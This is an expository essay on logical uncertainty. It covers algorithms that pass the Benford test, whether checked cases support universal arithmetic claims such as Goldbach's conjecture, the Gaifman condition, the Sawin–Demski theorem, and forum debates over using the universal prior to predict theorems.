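One natural approach is to draw random programs, favour short ones, and trust those that have predicted earlier answers well. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of forum posts, describes such a method, inspired by Solomonoff induction, and reports that it surprisingly fails the Benford test. Elsewhere in the series, Garrabrant (2015) constructs a simple program whose output this method never learns to predict with the right probabilities.

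The algorithm that passes looks for a reference class, meaning a set of similar sentences whose frequency it can use. To answer sentence number N, it considers all programs of up to log N bits that accept N within the time limit. Each program can serve as X, which defines a candidate reference class, or as Y, which tests a candidate by selecting a subset in which the frequency might be different.

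The algorithm also considers N + 1 candidate answers P, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/N. For each combination it finds the first Q sentences that both X and Y accept and whose truth it can settle in time, and calculates the fraction F that are true. The score of the combination is the larger of two numbers:

- the length of X in bits
- |F − P| × √Q / (length of Y × √(log log Q))

A low score means that X is short and the challenge from Y has not shown P to be wrong. For each P and Y, the algorithm picks the X with the lowest score. It then rates each P by the highest of these scores over all Y, and returns the P with the lowest rating.

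To prove that this works, suppose the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p, which a program Z recognises. If P is close to p, choosing Z as the reference class keeps the score below some constant C against every challenger, because no selection from the pattern has a frequency far from p. If P instead differs from p by a fixed amount, let Z be the challenger. Any reference class longer than C bits scores more than C. A shorter reference class, combined with Z, selects members of the pattern, so F approaches p and therefore stays away from P. The score then grows roughly with the square root of Q until it exceeds C. There are only finitely many programs shorter than C bits, so for large enough N the algorithm rejects every P that is not close to p.

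### How slowly the answers improve

The theorem concerns a limit and gives no guarantee about any particular sentence. Suppose that Z is 20 bits long, that no other program accepts the sentence in time, and that exactly 30.1 per cent of the settled members of the pattern are true. Z then plays both parts. Every P for which the second number stays at or below 20 has the same score, and the algorithm tries candidates from 0 upwards and keeps the first of those that tie:

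| Settled members | Candidates that tie | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 to 0.95 | 0 |
| 100 million | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 10 billion | 0.294 to 0.308 | 0.294 |
| 1 trillion | 0.3003 to 0.3017 | 0.3003 |

After a million settled cases, enough for any statistician to be confident of a figure near 0.30, the algorithm still outputs 0. It is also far too slow. Its running time for sentence number N is about N^4 times the limit T(N), times a logarithmic factor, and N^4 is 10^24 for the millionth sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues say they do not intend the algorithm for practical use, and offer it to show that a method can have the property.

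The theorem also doesn't cover the shortcut people use to reach 0.301. They take the frequency from ordinary powers of 3, whose first digits they can calculate. Those powers don't form an irreducible pattern, because a short program can also calculate their first digits and select only the powers that start with a 1. The theorem guarantees that the algorithm reaches the right limit only by learning from members of the hard sequence that it has settled itself, and people have settled two of them.

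### Sentences that the axioms leave open

Every sentence in an irreducible pattern is provable or refutable. To see what the algorithm does with other sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues take a sentence and keep adding pairs of negations in front of it, which changes its length but not its meaning. If the original sentence is provable, the sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability 1, so the algorithm's answers approach 1. If it is refutable, they approach 0. If it is neither, nobody knows whether the answers approach a limit.

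The authors also did not try to make the algorithm's probabilities consistent with each other. It might give two sentences probabilities that add up to more than 1 even after proving that the sentences exclude each other. The authors left open whether any method could pass the generalised test and also converge to a coherent set of probabilities for all sentences. The later *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence and learns such patterns in a different way.

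Undecidable sentences are harder to handle when they are mixed with decidable ones. *Benford Test with Gaps* considers sequences in which each sentence appears to be true, false or undecidable at random, with fixed frequencies. A reasoner who waits for proofs sees only the true and false ones, and cannot tell an undecidable sentence from one with a long proof. The post reports no known algorithm that handles such sequences correctly, and it proves that no algorithm can meet a somewhat stronger requirement.

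## Whether checked cases support a universal claim

For most famous conjectures, each instance is easy to check and only the general claim is out of reach. A sentence about 3↑ⁿ3, by contrast, is one that hardly anyone will ever settle. Gowers (2023) calls it a simple empirical fact that mathematicians judge unproved statements more or less probable. They use phrases such as "almost certainly", which they might turn into betting odds if pressed. It is much less clear how far a long run of confirmed cases should move those odds.

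### Long records and late failures

Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi (2014), in *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*, confirmed that every even number from 4 to 4 × 10^18 is the sum of two primes. They reached that limit in April 2012 and later double-checked the first tenth of the range, according to the project's log, *Goldbach conjecture verification*. The makers of Gridbach, a grid-computing system, say they are extending the record, but *GoldbachGPU* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) still gives 4 × 10^18 as the state of the art. Llorente-Saguer's program checked every even number up to 10^12 in 41 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

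To check an even number n, such a program tries small primes p in turn until n − p is also prime, which seldom takes many tries. A curve that Llorente-Saguer fitted to the earlier project's data suggests that no n up to 10^12 needs a p much above 2,000. The numbers tested therefore satisfy Goldbach's conjecture by a wide margin.

Other conjectures also passed every early test and turned out to be false:

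| Claim | No failure up to | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pólya's conjecture | 906,150,256 | 906,150,257 |
| Mertens conjecture | 10^16 | Exists, but nobody has found it |
| The logarithmic integral exceeds the prime count | 10^19 | Somewhere below about 1.4 × 10^316 |

Alan Baker, in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), describes how George Pólya arrived at his conjecture in 1919. Pólya counted the prime factors of each number with repetition, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. He noticed that, whatever the value of n, at least half of the numbers up to n seemed to have an odd count. The pattern held up to 100 and then, when he extended the calculation, up to 1,500, so he conjectured in print that it always holds. C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that it fails somewhere, and Minoru Tanaka found the smallest failure in 1980.

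The Mertens conjecture concerns a similar running total. Each number adds 0 if the square of a prime divides it, and otherwise +1 if it has an even number of prime factors or −1 if it has an odd number. Franz Mertens tabulated the total up to 10,000 in 1897 and conjectured that, for every n above 1, the total up to n stays between −√n and √n. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985 without finding a specific n for which the total falls outside these bounds.

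The logarithmic integral, the integral of 1/ln t from 2 to x, estimates the number of primes up to x. It is about 130 too high at a million, and too high everywhere that anyone has checked. But in the 1910s J. E. Littlewood proved that the prime count eventually exceeds it. Paseau's *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias* (2021) gives a bound of 1.4 × 10^316 on where this first happens. Paseau adds that anyone can invent a conjecture whose first counterexample is any chosen number N, such as "every number is smaller than N", so only natural conjectures are useful examples of a claim that fails after many successful checks.

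The independence assumption would have predicted two of these failures. If the scores were independent fair coin tosses, Pólya's running total would cross zero infinitely often with probability 1, and Mertens's total would repeatedly exceed its bounds. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest swings of a coin-tossing total exceed √n by a factor that grows like √(log log n). But log log n is only about 3.6 when n is 10^16, which helps explain why nobody has seen a failure of Mertens's conjecture. As with Euler's conjecture about fourth powers, counting cases would have made a mathematician steadily more confident in a false claim.

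### Are small numbers a biased sample?

Gottlob Frege argued in 1884 that arithmetic is poor ground for induction because a number's position in the series affects its properties, whereas one place is as good as another for a physical experiment. Baker developed this argument in 2007. He called a number "minute" if people could write it down in decimal notation with ordinary exponents, which includes 10^8000 but excludes towers of exponents.

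1. Every instance that anyone can check is a minute number.
2. Infinitely many numbers are therefore beyond anyone's reach.
3. The size of a number makes a difference to its properties.
4. Any sample of checked instances is therefore biased.
5. Checked instances therefore give no support to a claim about all numbers.

Differences between small and large numbers illustrate the third step. No number between 200 and 300 has more than eight prime factors, while some of the hundred numbers after 10^10 do. Primes and squares are also rarer among the larger numbers. Paseau compares Goldbach's conjecture with the identity sin²θ + cos²θ = 1. Someone who knew no trigonometry but had tested the identity at 4 × 10^18 random angles would have evidence from all around the circle. The same number of Goldbach cases would all come from the start of an infinite sequence, and Paseau expects most people to find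 them less convincing.

Sean Walsh and Daniel Waxman reply that scientists also sample only what is close to them in space and time, yet their inductions are often sound. Baker answers that there is no reason to think nearness to us affects how ravens behave, whereas everyone knows that a number's size affects its properties. Baker's answer seems right, but it defends only the fourth step.

An older tradition holds that checked cases can support a universal mathematical claim. In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), George Pólya set out rules for weighing such evidence. Confirming a consequence of a conjecture makes the conjecture more credible, especially if the consequence would have been surprising had the conjecture been false, or if it differs from those confirmed before. The philosopher James Franklin argued in 1987 that this support is a matter of logic, in mathematics as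 much as in science. On his view, if the first million digits of π look evenly mixed, it is reasonable to expect the same of the next million, and the uniformity of nature cannot explain why, since the digits could not have been different. David Corfield, in *Towards a Philosophy of Real Mathematics* (2003), read Pólya's rules as Bayesian and emphasized evidence that mathematicians use besides counting confirmed cases, such as analogies between fields and proofs of special cases.

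Paseau gives several examples of how much such background matters. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. An early version of "sufficiently large" was 3 to the power 3^15, a number with nearly seven million digits. No one could check every odd number below that, but only finitely many cases remained open, and each confirmed case removed one of them. Harald Helfgott proved the full claim, for every odd number from 7, in 2013. For Goldbach's conjecture, as the independence argument suggested, the small cases are the most likely to fail. The same holds for Legendre's conjecture, that a prime always lies between n² and (n + 1)². The checked cases are small ones, so the bias in the sample strengthens the evidence for both conjectures.

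Baker has since changed his mind. He still thinks that checked cases are a biased sample, but he now thinks that the bias strengthens them. To test a supposed limit on human endurance, one would rather measure a thousand professional athletes than a thousand people chosen at random, because an athlete is more likely to exceed the limit. Baker thinks the numbers up to 1,000 resemble the athletes:

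- They contain a dense mixture of primes, squares, Fibonacci numbers and so on. Above 500², by contrast, whole runs of a thousand numbers contain no square.
- They include most of the boundary cases, where general claims often break. Goldbach's conjecture has to exclude 2, the smallest positive even number.
- They include rare combinations. The only numbers that are both squares and Fibonacci numbers are 0, 1 and 144.

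He also drops his only example of a conjecture that might hold for every minute number and then fail, the claim that the logarithmic integral of n is always greater than the number of primes up to n. The known upper bound on the first failure used to be too large to write down, but it is now about 10^316, which counts as minute.

This account works well for claims that fail because one number has an odd combination of properties. It fits Pólya's conjecture badly, because small numbers are a weak test of any claim whose failure builds up slowly. Pólya's 1,500 cases included all of Baker's first thousand, and the only peculiar thing about 906,150,257 is that a running total happened to rise above zero there.

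### The calculation depends on the rival hypothesis

Suppose a reasoner gives "every number has Q" a probability of 1/2, and then checks every number up to 10^18 without finding a failure. The claim implied this result with certainty. If R is the probability of the same result on the rival hypothesis, her new probability is

P(every number has Q) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × R)

If the claim is false, each number might fail independently with a probability of 1 per cent, a rival hypothesis we can call "scattered failures". After a thousand numbers pass, R is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. After 10^18 pass, R has more than four quadrillion zeros after the decimal point, and the conjecture is practically certain.

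Alternatively, the first failure might lie near 10^k, with k equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000 ("one late failure"). Checking up to 10^18 excludes 18 of the 1,000 possibilities, so R is 0.982 and the conjecture's probability rises to 1/1.982, or about 0.505. The reasoner would have to check up to about 10^889 to reach 90 per cent.

| Rival hypothesis | After 1,000 numbers | After 10^18 numbers |
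|---|---|---|
| Scattered failures | 0.99996 | Almost exactly 1 |
| One late failure | 0.501 | 0.505 |
| Half the rival weight on each | 0.667 | 0.671 |

The last row seems closest to how mathematicians behave. Checking a thousand cases is enough to rule out scattered failures, which raises the conjecture's probability from 1/2 to 2/3. The next quintillion checks add less than half a percentage point. A reasoner with these beliefs therefore has good reason to check the first thousand numbers but little reason to go much further.

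Baker's 2007 argument amounts to a claim about R. Checked cases give no support only if R is exactly 1, meaning the reasoner is certain beforehand that any counterexample lies beyond the cases she can check. The argument does not justify that certainty, although with a value such as 0.982 the checked cases would give very little support.

A reasoner who expects one late failure can still be very confident about the next cases she checks. The chance of a first failure near 10^19 is 0.495/982, or about 0.05 per cent. She would pay 99.9 cents for a dollar wager that no number up to 10^19 fails, but only 50 cents for a dollar wager that no number ever fails.

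Pólya's 1,500 cases were running totals, so each shared almost all its content with the one before. A plausible rival to his conjecture is that the scores behave like coin tosses. If coin tosses had decided the scores from 3 onwards, the total would have had about a 2 per cent chance of staying at or below zero up to 1,500. Starting from even odds between the conjecture and this rival, the evidence raises the probability of the conjecture to about 98 per cent. That is far below what 1,500 independent successes would give, and the conjecture was still false. The narrow margins should also have made Pólya cautious, since the total was exactly zero nine times in his range, the last time at 586.

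Under Cramér's random model, the number of ways to write an even number as the sum of two primes tends to grow with the number. An even number near 4 × 10^18 would have about 10^15 ways, and Goldbach's conjecture would fail there only if every one of them were missing. A single counterexample among such large numbers is therefore believable only if the primes have some structure that nobody has noticed.

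Isolated checks of much larger numbers may also help, again depending on the rival hypothesis. A second program by Llorente-Saguer wrote 10^1000 as 26,981 plus a number that passes a randomised test for being prime, with less than one chance in 10^15 of a false pass. If the rival is that Goldbach's conjecture fails for every even number beyond some 10^k, this single result would do more to exclude low values of k than the checks of every even number up to 4 × 10^18. It provides almost no evidence against a single exception among very large numbers.

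A simplicity prior still gives weight to hypotheses on which a claim first fails at a very large number. The number 10^500 has a shorter description than most twenty-digit numbers, so "every number except 10^500 has Q" keeps a fair amount of weight. The earlier model, in which ten cases brought a claim of weight 2^(−10) to even odds, left out such hypotheses because the only alternative it considered was a fair coin. No one can check enough cases to rule them all out, so the final probability of the universal claim depends on how its weight compares with their total weight.

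### The Gaifman condition

Even the reasoner who expects one late failure would become certain of the conjecture if she could check past 10^1000. The Gaifman condition guarantees this kind of eventual success. It requires that

P(every n has Q) = limit of P(the first n numbers have Q) as n grows

The universal claim implies each of its finite parts, so for any coherent assignment the left side is never larger than the right. The condition forbids a gap between them. It matters for learning because, once the first n numbers have passed, conditioning gives

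P(every n has Q, given the first n) = P(every n has Q) / P(the first n have Q)

If the claim starts above zero, this ratio approaches 1 exactly when the condition holds.

However many cases a reasoner confirms, her confidence in a universal claim will stay short of certainty if she gives some probability to a counterexample that she could never reach by counting. Suppose she gives 0.45 to "every number has Q", 0.45 to a failure at some ordinary number, and 0.1 to a failure only at a nonstandard number, one larger than every ordinary number. As she confirms more cases, the probability of an ordinary failure falls towards zero, and the probability of the universal claim rises towards 0.45/0.55, or about 82 per cent, but never beyond it. Demski's prior permits this, while the prior of Hutter and his co-authors excludes it.

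Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, explain why the condition is natural. If individuals form a sequence, "all swans are white" means that swan 1 is white, swan 2 is white, and so on, and nothing else. An empiricist may hold that no uncertainty about the general claim should remain once every observation is in. Someone with more practical aims may say that inductive logic only has to deal with the things people will come across, which they can always list. Mercier and colleagues also prove that the condition follows from the ordinary laws of probability, and so need not be a separate axiom, if every model under consideration contains only objects that have names in the language.

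The condition promises nothing about speed. One late failure satisfies it perfectly, and still leaves the conjecture at 0.505 after 10^18 checks.

The condition also has a disturbing consequence when combined with coherence. If a finite calculation settles whether a number has Q, every true instance is a theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) and already has probability 1. The limit on the right side is then 1 whenever the universal claim is true. A coherent reasoner who satisfies the condition therefore gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false before checking any numbers, and so has nothing left to learn from cases. A real reasoner could at best approach such probabilities over time, which raises the question of whether any program can do this.

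### The theorem of Sawin and Demski

Whether checked cases support a sentence depends on how many quantifiers it has. Goldbach's conjecture states that every number passes a certain finite check. Logicians call such "for all" sentences Π₁. The twin prime conjecture is a "for all, there exists" sentence, or Π₂, because it states that for every n there is a pair of twin primes above n. No finite check could refute it.

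As a rational agent sees more and more examples of a true "for all" sentence, the probability it gives the sentence should, it seems, approach 1. At a workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that if a computable method with "some plausible coherence properties" behaves this way, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true "for all, there exists" sentences. MIRI published the result in December 2014.

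The argument below is a reconstruction, and their own assumptions and proof may differ in detail. Let a program produce an estimate Pₜ(A) for every sentence A at every time t. Assume three things:

- **Computability:** anyone can calculate Pₜ(A) by running the program.
- **Belief in true universal claims:** if A is a true "for all" sentence, the estimates for A approach 1.
- **Consistency in the limit:** if PA proves that A implies B, and the estimates for A approach 1, so do those for B. If the estimates for not-A approach 1, those for A approach 0.

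Gödel's method of self-reference lets us write a sentence about the probabilities the program assigns to that same sentence. Let S be the claim "for every n there is a time t after n at which Pₜ(S) is below 1 per cent". A finite calculation produces each estimate, so S is a "for all, there exists" sentence.

1. Suppose S is false. Then from some time n onwards, the estimate for S never drops below 1 per cent.
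2. "After time n, the estimate for S never drops below 1 per cent" is then a true "for all" sentence. By the second assumption, its estimates approach 1.
3. PA proves that this sentence implies not-S. By the third assumption, the estimates for not-S approach 1 and those for S approach 0.
4. The estimate for S therefore does drop below 1 per cent after time n, which contradicts step 1.

So S is true, but the program's estimate for it falls below 1 per cent infinitely often. If the estimates converge, their limit is at most 1 per cent. The same argument works for a threshold of one in a million, and the sentence stays short because it only has to contain the program and the threshold.

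Each instance of S is a sentence of the form "at some time after n, the estimate for S is below 1 per cent". Every instance is true and can be proved by running the program for long enough. A reasoner watching the program could confirm a million instances while the program's estimate for S kept falling back below 1 per cent. So although the program learns about simple "for all" sentences from their instances, it fails to do so for "for all n, there is some later time" sentences such as S.

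A variation on the argument shows that such a program's estimates cannot settle for every sentence. Let D be the claim that a certain marker is "low" from some time onwards. The marker starts at "low", switches to "high" when the program's estimate for D rises above 2/3, and switches back when the estimate falls below 1/3. If the marker settled at "low", D would follow from a true "for all" sentence, so the estimates for D would approach 1 and switch the marker to "high". If it settled at "high", another true "for all" sentence would refute D, so the estimates would approach 0 and switch the marker to "low". The marker therefore never settles, and the estimate for D keeps rising above 2/3 and falling below 1/3.

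This explains why no program can converge on a prior like that of Hutter and his co-authors. A program that settles on a probability for every sentence, and becomes consistent in the limit, must settle on a probability below 1 for at least one true "for all" sentence. Sentences like S and D are artificial, and the argument gives no reason to think a program would go wrong about twin primes. But designers have no general rule for identifying which ordinary sentences avoid this problem.

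### Probabilities that arithmetic cannot define

Mercier and colleagues start from a related demand that Putnam made of inductive logic. He wanted a language rich enough for science, which needs at least arithmetic, and probabilities that a "learning machine" could use. The framework that Gaifman and Snir set out in 1982 supplies the rich language. It adds "empirical" symbols to the language of arithmetic, such as a predicate for "the nth swan is white". All models share the ordinary natural numbers and ordinary arithmetic, and differ only in the empirical facts. The probabilities obey three axioms:

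- A sentence that is true in all these models has probability 1.
- If two sentences are never true together, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities.
- The Gaifman condition holds.

A reasoner that takes arithmetic as given and is uncertain only about the swans gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and probability 0 to every false one. It therefore already has the right answer to the twin prime conjecture and to every other open problem about the natural numbers.

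No program can calculate such probabilities, and no formula of arithmetic can define them. A formula defines a function if it correctly describes the function's values, here to any desired accuracy. Every computable function is definable in this sense, and so are many functions that no program can calculate, such as the one that marks which programs eventually halt. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that truth in arithmetic is not definable, because a formula that picked out exactly the true sentences could be used to write a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. In the Gaifman–Snir framework, the true sentences of arithmetic are exactly those with probability 1, so a formula that defined the probabilities would also define truth.

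Gaifman and Snir knew this and proposed a way around it. They called a probability function definable if arithmetic can define its values on simple empirical sentences, such as "swan 3 is white and swan 5 is not". Those values fix all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that these simple sentences contain no arithmetic apart from the names of numbers, so the proposal gives up the rich language that the framework was meant to provide. One could instead keep the arithmetical sentences with only a few quantifiers, but the probabilities would then be computable only for sentences whose quantifiers all have explicit bounds, such as "for all n below 1,000".

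Mercier and colleagues show that the Gaifman condition causes the same trouble even without fixing the natural numbers in advance. Suppose the condition holds and the models are all the models of PA, including nonstandard ones. Every true sentence that a finite search can confirm is provable, so it has probability 1. The condition then gives probability 1 to every "for all" sentence whose instances can all be confirmed this way. For example, if the twin prime conjecture is true, then for each n a finite search finds a pair above n, so each instance has probability 1, and by the condition so does the conjecture. Repeating the argument for sentences with more quantifiers shows that the probabilities agree with truth in the ordinary natural numbers for every sentence of arithmetic, so Tarski's theorem applies again.

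They therefore weaken the framework by dropping the Gaifman condition and replacing truth in the ordinary numbers with provability in PA. The remaining requirement is coherence, which some definable assignments satisfy. One can build such an assignment by starting from PA and running Demski's process with the sentences in a fixed order instead of a random one. Every sentence in the finished theory then gets probability 1, and the rest get 0.

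A reasoner whose probabilities are all zero or one cannot learn from evidence, because conditioning never changes them. Mercier and colleagues solve this by mixing several such assignments. Suppose one theory starts from "swan 1 is white" and another from its negation, each with weight 1/2. Seeing that swan 1 is white moves all the weight to the first theory, so the reasoner also becomes certain of everything else in that theory. This proves that a reasoner with a definable prior can learn from evidence, but it is hardly a sensible way to learn. Demski's prior is a more useful mixture, because its random theories also allow generalisation from cases.

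As with Demski's prior, a program can only approximate the mixture, revising its answers whenever it finds a contradiction. Its answers eventually become right and stay right, so logicians call the mixture limit-computable.

Mercier and colleagues prove that coherent assignments cannot do better. One might hope for a program that at least produces rising lower bounds, so that a user could know that a probability is 0.6 or more. But lower bounds for A and for not-A squeeze the probability of A from both sides, because the two must add up to 1. Such a program would therefore calculate the probabilities to any accuracy. One could then use it to decide all of arithmetic in a consistent way:

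1. Take the sentences in order, keeping a list of choices made so far. The list always has a positive probability.
2. For the next sentence A, calculate the probability of the list together with A, and of the list together with not-A, more and more accurately.
3. At least one of the two is positive, and the calculation eventually shows this. Add that sentence to the list.

The resulting list would be consistent with PA and would contain either A or not-A for every sentence A. J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a list.

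### What a machine can do with this

A machine that has to give a probability by a deadline cannot wait for its estimates to converge. Mercier and colleagues regard limit-computable probabilities as useless for finite reasoners, because the user never knows how close the current estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about limits, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. The verdict is fair as a description of what limit-computability guarantees, but somewhat severe on particular programs, whose early estimates may be good even if nobody can prove it.

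The designer of such a machine has to accept one of two limitations. A machine that treats every "for all" sentence as true until it is refuted will eventually be right about Goldbach's conjecture, because it will correct itself if a counterexample turns up. By the argument about D, however, it must either keep revising its verdict on some sentence forever or violate the logical relations between sentences even in the limit. A machine whose probabilities all settle into a coherent assignment avoids both problems, but its probabilities for some true universal claims will stay below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues take this second approach in *Logical Induction*, where the probabilities are computable at every stage but become coherent only in the limit.

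Mercier and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement. A program could assign probabilities over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may contradict one another in ways nobody has noticed. It would not have to accept B until it had learned both A and "A implies B", a requirement close to Garber's rule. They have not shown that such a program would learn well from cases.

The universal question is also the least practical of the three test questions to bet on. The buyer of a bet on "every number has Q" loses if someone finds a counterexample, but she wins only if someone proves the claim, however many cases are confirmed. If the claim is true but independent of the agreed axioms, neither side is ever paid. A bet that Q holds for every number below 10^19 has a definite end, after which both parties know who was right and can adjust their next prices.

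## Learning from a stream of proved theorems

A mathematician who keeps proving theorems can use the sentences she has settled as evidence about the open ones. She might look for a rule that predicts the truth values of sentences, using the settled ones as data. Or she might start with probabilities for all sentences and condition on each theorem as she proves it. In both approaches, any collection of computable hypotheses leaves out the correct one, because no program can list all the truths of arithmetic and nothing else.

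### Sentences as numbered bits

cousin_it (2018), in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, proposed a way to predict theorems with Solomonoff's universal prior. Number all the sentences of arithmetic, and let bit N be 1 if sentence N is provable and 0 if it is refutable. A program searches through the proofs of Peano arithmetic (PA), shortest first. Whenever it settles sentence N, the reasoner conditions the universal prior on the value of bit N, and her probabilities for all the other bits shift.

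Demski had rejected this idea, partly because theorems arrive in no fixed order, but cousin_it suspected that the problems Demski listed were not real. The universal prior is a probability distribution over whole sequences, so the reasoner can condition on "bit 7 is 1" without knowing the first six bits.

The proposal looked promising because every provable sentence eventually gets probability 1, when the search reaches its proof, and patterns among the bits might give good estimates long before that. Suppose a simple test picks out a set of sentences that are all provable, some only by enormous proofs. After seeing enough examples, the reasoner should become confident of the rest. She might also discover a rule of inference by noticing that B has a 1 whenever A and "A implies B" both do. cousin_it did not mind if the probabilities of undecidable sentences, such as the consistency of PA,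 never converged.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, asked which results supported the claim that the universal prior picks up every computable regularity. The closest result she knew of covered much less, and cousin_it retracted the proposal.

### What the theorem about selected bits covers

That result comes from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which is about sequences in which a rule fixes some of the bits and the others are arbitrary. In the sequence 00 11 00 00 11, for example, every bit in an even position repeats the one before it, while the bits in odd positions follow no rule. A rule here is a program that always halts and, given the bits so far, either predicts the next one or makes no prediction. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions and they are all correct, the universal prior's probability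 for the correct bit approaches 1 at the positions the rule predicts.

This holds only for the rescaled version of the prior, because programs that print the sequence so far and then stop can have a large share of the weight at certain points. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of doubled bits for which the unrescaled probabilities of the repeated bits do not converge to 1.

Kosoy's main objection was that the theorem concerns the next bit, after the reasoner has seen all the earlier ones. Suppose a rule guarantees that two future bits will be equal, as it would for a sentence and a longer equivalent sentence. Nobody had proved that the reasoner would give both bits the same probability before seeing either. In cousin_it's proposal, the reasoner normally has to assign probabilities without having seen all the earlier bits, because most of them are still open.

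The rule must also always finish, which excludes a program that looks for a proof of each sentence, because it never finishes on a sentence that has neither a proof nor a refutation. Lattimore and colleagues suspected that their theorem is false for rules that may run forever instead of abstaining. The theorem could therefore apply to sentences that a simple test can recognise, but it does not cover provability in general.

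The 2011 result also gave no rate of convergence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, point out that the 2011 proof relies on an unpublished result, of which they could find no public version, and they give their own bounds. The error at each position is the probability given to the wrong bit. If a k-bit program generates the whole sequence, the errors add up to at most about 0.69k plus a constant. If a k-bit rule fixes only some of the bits, the squares of the errors at those positions add up to at most a constant times k⁴ × 2^(2k). For some rules, the sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether the exponential bound can be improved.

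They obtain a much better bound when the stream alternates between items and labels, and a k-bit program working within a fixed time limit gives the correct label for every item. The squared errors on the labels then add up to at most a constant times k³ × (log k)⁴. Increasing k from 20 to 40 makes this bound about 18 times larger and the general bound about 18 trillion times larger.

A stream of theorems would fit this format if each sentence were an item and the verdict on it were the label. The reasoner would no longer have to number the sentences or wait for them in order. But no program labels every sentence of arithmetic correctly, so the bound applies only if the stream is restricted to certain kinds of sentence, such as claims about the output of calculations with a known time limit. Given enough time, the reasoner could settle those herself by running the calculations.

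### A correct hypothesis that never wins

cousin_it had relied on a principle that sounds obviously true: if a hypothesis starts with a positive probability and every observation agrees with it, its probability should approach 1. While answering Kosoy, he found a counterexample.

Let the hypothesis be "all even bits are 0". The prior gives weight 1/2 to a process that makes all even bits 0 and tosses a fair coin for each odd bit. It gives the other 1/2 to a process that makes all odd bits 0 and tosses a coin for each even bit. The reasoner then sees nothing but zeros:

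| Bit | Weight of "all even bits are 0" before the bit | P(bit is 0) | Weight after the bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

At each odd bit, the process that makes odd bits 0 predicts the 0 with certainty and gains weight. At the next even bit, the process that makes even bits 0 gains the same amount back. The weight of "all even bits are 0" therefore alternates between 1/3 and 1/2 forever. After a million zeros, the reasoner still gives each even bit only a 2/3 probability of being 0, and each odd bit 3/4.

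This mixture fails because neither process can account for the whole sequence, and the mixture assigns probability 0 to an endless run of zeros. The universal prior would handle this sequence, since one of its programs prints only zeros. cousin_it said he would be surprised if the universal prior failed in this way on computable hypotheses, but he had no proof that it couldn't.

Garrabrant replied with a case in which the problem is worse. Let every even bit be 1 and let the odd bits follow no computable pattern. One hypothesis, E, predicts the even bits perfectly and treats the odd bits as coin tosses. Now add a hypothesis K that somehow knows all the odd bits. Each odd bit doubles the weight of K relative to E. Suppose K agrees with E on three even bits out of four, and on the fourth gives a 90 per cent chance of a 0. That mistake divides its relative weight by ten. Over eight bits, the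 weight of K relative to E changes by a factor of

2⁴ × 0.1 = 1.6

K therefore comes to dominate the mixture, and the reasoner's probability for the correct value of every eighth bit falls towards 10 per cent. Garrabrant described this as gaining trust on the odd bits and spending it on the even ones.

cousin_it generalised the example. Take any prior P, including the universal prior, and a sequence whose even bits are all 1 and whose odd bits are always the ones P considers less likely. Mix P equally with a hypothesis that knows the odd bits but treats the even bits as coin tosses. The mixture never gives an even bit more than a 2/3 chance of being 1.

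Garrabrant concluded that if the universal prior learns such patterns, it is because of which hypotheses it contains rather than how it combines them. If a computable K predicted the odd bits correctly, another program could copy K's predictions for them and always predict 1 for the even bits. That program would gain as much as K on the odd bits, lose nothing on the even ones, and eventually get more weight than K. If K is uncomputable, no program can do this. But in logical induction, adding uncomputable hypotheses does no harm, because a hypothesis can predict one pattern well without gaining control over the predictions for the others.

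cousin_it asked whether this was a complaint about Bayesian reasoning in general. Garrabrant said that it was, but only for cases in which the prior gives the real world a probability of 0. Mathematics is such a case for any computable prior that treats whole lists of truths as its hypotheses.

### The program that searches for proofs

Wei Dai made a different objection, which would apply even if the universal prior learned every pattern. A program could search all proofs in PA up to length 10^100 and, for each sentence, print 1 if it finds a proof, 0 if it finds a refutation, and the result of a coin toss otherwise. The program is short because 10^100 takes only a few symbols to write, and it matches every bit the reasoner will ever receive because those bits all come from far shorter proofs. Dai could think of no comparably short program that did as well, except the same program with a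 different limit. After enough theorems, nearly all the weight would belong to programs of this type.

The reasoner would then be almost certain that the trillionth prime ends in 3, since a proof of this fits easily within the limit. She would also be almost certain whether the next case is true, if a proof or refutation were short enough. For any sentence beyond the limit she would say 1/2. The proposal began as a way to learn from patterns, but the pattern that best fits a list of theorems is that they can all be proved, so she would give the same answers as Steiner's robot with an astronomical amount of time for deduction.

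Dai considered feeding the universal prior a human mathematician's probability estimates instead of proofs. He expected programs that imitated that particular person to eventually have the most weight.

### Charging for running time

cousin_it accepted that slow programs would dominate, and suggested a prior that rewards fast ones. Steiner pointed out that a reward for speed alone goes wrong in the opposite way, because the fastest way to reproduce a list of known results is to store the list. A useful prior has to charge for both length and time. cousin_it mentioned the speed prior, an existing alternative to the universal prior, in which the cost of a program is its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time.

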